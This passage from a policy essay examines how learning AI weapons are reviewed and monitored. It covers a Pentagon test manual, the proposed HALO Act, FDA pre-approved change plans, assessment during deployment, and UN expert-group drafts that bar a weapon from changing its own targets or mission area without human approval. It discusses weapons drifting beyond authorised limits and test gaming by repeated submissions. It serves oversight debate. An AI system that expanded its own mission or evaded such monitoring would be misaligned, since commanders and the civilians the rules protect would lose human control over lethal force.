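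The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore seem not to cover at least the flight software of a drone that learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator. The Pentagon's operational test office wrote the manual and approves exceptions for the programmes it oversees. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, leaving fewer people to apply the manual.

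A bill in the U.S. Senate would turn part of this policy into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June 2026. Section 3(g) would require the Secretary of Defense to maintain procedures for continuous monitoring of AI-based weapons, "to the greatest extent possible". The procedures would have to identify when a change in the design or the operational environment calls for more testing or a new legal review. The aim is sufficient confidence that the weapon will still function as intended, avoid unintended attacks, resist interference and comply with the law.

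The bill's most useful part is the link between monitoring and legal review. Without it, engineers and lawyers can work from separate triggers, so engineers might retest a weapon after a new disguise appears but never tell the people who approved its use. The bill still leaves the department to decide what "sufficient confidence" means. Section 3(g) assigns that decision to the Secretary, in coordination with the test director, the research under secretary and the relevant armed service, so the government would continue to judge its own weapons.

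Other sections of the bill would bar a weapon from expanding its own permitted targets, area or duration without explicit human authorisation, and would require the military to keep records detailed enough for a review after an attack. An older rule bars a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting new targets after losing contact, and the bill would extend that rule to autonomous weapons.

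The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it. It is not law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Changes approved in advance

Repeated reviews would be less of a burden if reviewers could approve a range of updates at once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to authorise planned changes to a device along with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

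The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without filing a new application. If a change fails the tests in the plan, the manufacturer should not install it. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA also asks whether updates will happen automatically and whether they will differ from one device to another. A plan can therefore cover some forms of adaptation that European aviation guidance leaves out.

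A plan for the vehicle recogniser might let engineers retrain it on new photographs of disguised tanks but not add a new class of target. The plan might also require them to keep a replay store of civilian vehicles and an independent assessor to test each version on 30,000 sealed images. Any new mistake on a civilian vehicle would send the update back for a full review. The reviewers would decide which changes count as significant before the first update was made, and the assessor would only apply their decision. Article 36 does not obviously prevent a state from working this way, since it leaves the procedure open.

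The plan would also have to limit how often a supplier can try again. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unacceptable version 5% of the time. If the supplier submits 20 such versions, and each gets a fresh and independent set of images, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If the assessor reuses the same images to test each new version, the supplier could gradually learn from the results which versions pass. The assessor should therefore record every failed attempt and raise the standard for passing as failures accumulate.

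The larger problem is that someone has to foresee the changes. A hospital's patients and scanners may change over the years, but an enemy adapts in order to defeat the software. A plan that covers tanks under camouflage nets may not cover tanks under tyres, and an army is most likely to want an urgent update for a disguise that nobody predicted. A broader plan would allow more of these updates, but reviewers would know less about what they were approving. Advance approval looks best suited to frequent, similar updates, such as adding photographs from a new season, with everything else going to a full review.

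### Assessment during deployment

Kwik assumes that some failures will get through any review, and proposes that militaries reassess a system throughout its use. They would review the system repeatedly, and those who deploy it would also make repeated assessments. Both processes would use what people learn from failures to inform later decisions.

In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an army carefully tests autonomous drones, including on typical local clothing, and then uses them for a month. The drones still kill several civilians because they misidentify certain traditional patterns from a particular angle. Similar incidents occur in several platoons that use the same drones in the region. Kwik accepts that the first deaths may be a genuine accident, but argues that militaries can do much more to prevent the next ones.

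The example depends on the army pooling its reports. If ten platoons each experience one such incident, every commander can treat it as bad luck, but ten similar reports about identical software, seen together, suggest a common cause. The army could then restrict the drones in that region before engineers explain or correct the fault.

This approach uses failures in the field to decide whether a change is significant. The evidence comes from real conditions, including ones no tester imagined, but it arrives after people have died, and mistaken attacks are probably reported less completely than successful ones. An army would need to decide beforehand how many similar incidents lead to a restriction, or it may keep changing the limit under the pressure of a campaign. If a recogniser mistakes a bus for a tank, one confirmed case seems enough to justify at least a temporary restriction.

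Kwik presents the framework as best practice and does not claim that existing law requires it. The framework also assumes that military users act in good faith and have already met their duties to test and review. It can't replace a review before use, and it works best when all the weapons carry the same frozen version, because their reports then concern the same network.

### The United Nations text

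States have also tried to agree on common rules. The Group of Governmental Experts that wrote the draft on modifications works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a text. Every provision in its draft of 18 December 2025 was provisional until the group agreed on all of them.

Under that draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Mission parameters are the conditions people set beforehand, such as the kinds of target and the area of operation.

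A weapon could comply with this clause and still learn something dangerous. Suppose people have authorised it to attack tanks, and in the field it starts to label boarded-up buses as tanks. Its permitted target is still "tank", so on a narrow reading it has not modified any parameter. The clause would cover this case only if the parameters included the network's own criteria for recognising a tank, and the draft did not make clear whether they did. The clause would have worked better against a weapon that extended its own search area or added a new class of target. A separate monitor can also prevent those changes.

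On 3 September 2026 the group's chair told delegates that the revised draft now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). The same objection applies to "significantly" in the December draft. "Material" is a familiar legal word, but it doesn't specify how large a change must be to qualify or who measures it.

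The group adopted its final report on 4 September, and accounts of what stayed in the text are hard to reconcile. A few hours earlier, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate interpreted paragraph 36(d) as not ruling out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, that stay within mission parameters a human has already authorised. A clause on mission parameters was evidently still in the text at that point. Türkiye's interpretation would not rule out learning in use, provided that the weapon stayed within the authorised limits.

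*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares a draft of 5 June with the final report, which appeared on 14 September. According to the magazine, the final report omits the clause on reviewing modifications. It also omits a clause in the June draft that barred a weapon in operation from substantially changing its target or mission parameters unless a human made or approved the change. The magazine also reports that the final version sets no limit on the number of attacks a weapon can carry out autonomously.

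Both accounts could be true if delegates removed the clause that night. After Türkiye spoke, the chair stopped the clock and called the delegates back for the evening, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, 5 September. Alternatively, a weaker clause may have remained and the magazine did not count it. Neither account mentions real-time machine learning in the final text, so the report is at best weak support for the claim that states have agreed to restrict learning in use.

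Another deleted provision, from the December draft, may matter more. It would have prohibited the use of a weapon if its effects in an attack could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A recogniser that keeps changing in the field could easily fail that test. According to 한겨레21, Israel's delegation replied that the law demands only a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available. The United States called the provision redundant. Austria pointed out that the provision had long been in the draft without objection, and said that it fully reflected existing law.

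The delegates also argued about whether states should have to ensure that these weapons are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan agreed that nobody could achieve it, but insisted that the weapons still had to be predictable. The magazine found none of the four terms in the final report. Without them, an assessor has less basis for demanding version histories or access to a network's internals.

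A paragraph on legal reviews was still in the text on 4 September. Türkiye read it as requiring each state to conduct reviews according to its own existing obligations, and added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. The ICRC reads Article 36 of Additional Protocol I as requiring parties to review modifications, so on that reading they would still have this duty even if the text no longer includes the separate clause on modifications. Losing the clause would leave a larger gap for other states.

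The report's definition of an autonomous weapon could widen what states have to review. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that this might include sensors and analysis software elsewhere in a network, which states might then have to review too. An update to image-recognition software on a distant server could then require a review even if nothing on the drone itself had changed. Sari says it is unclear whether the group intended this.

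In a working paper published in August, before the final session, the ICRC (2026) welcomed the draft report as a fair record of where states' views had converged, but said that several critical elements were still missing. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final text did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

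The treaty's Review Conference took up that question in Geneva in November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, supporters gradually weakened the proposal, replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropping a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding.

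Løvold favours a treaty and describes the result as a defeat, but the expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should bind states, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The group could restore a clause on learning, or define a significant change by its effect on civilian vehicles rather than with another qualifying adverb. Until states agree on such a rule, each government will decide for itself whether an update to its own weapon needs a new review, and it need not publish the measurements behind that decision.
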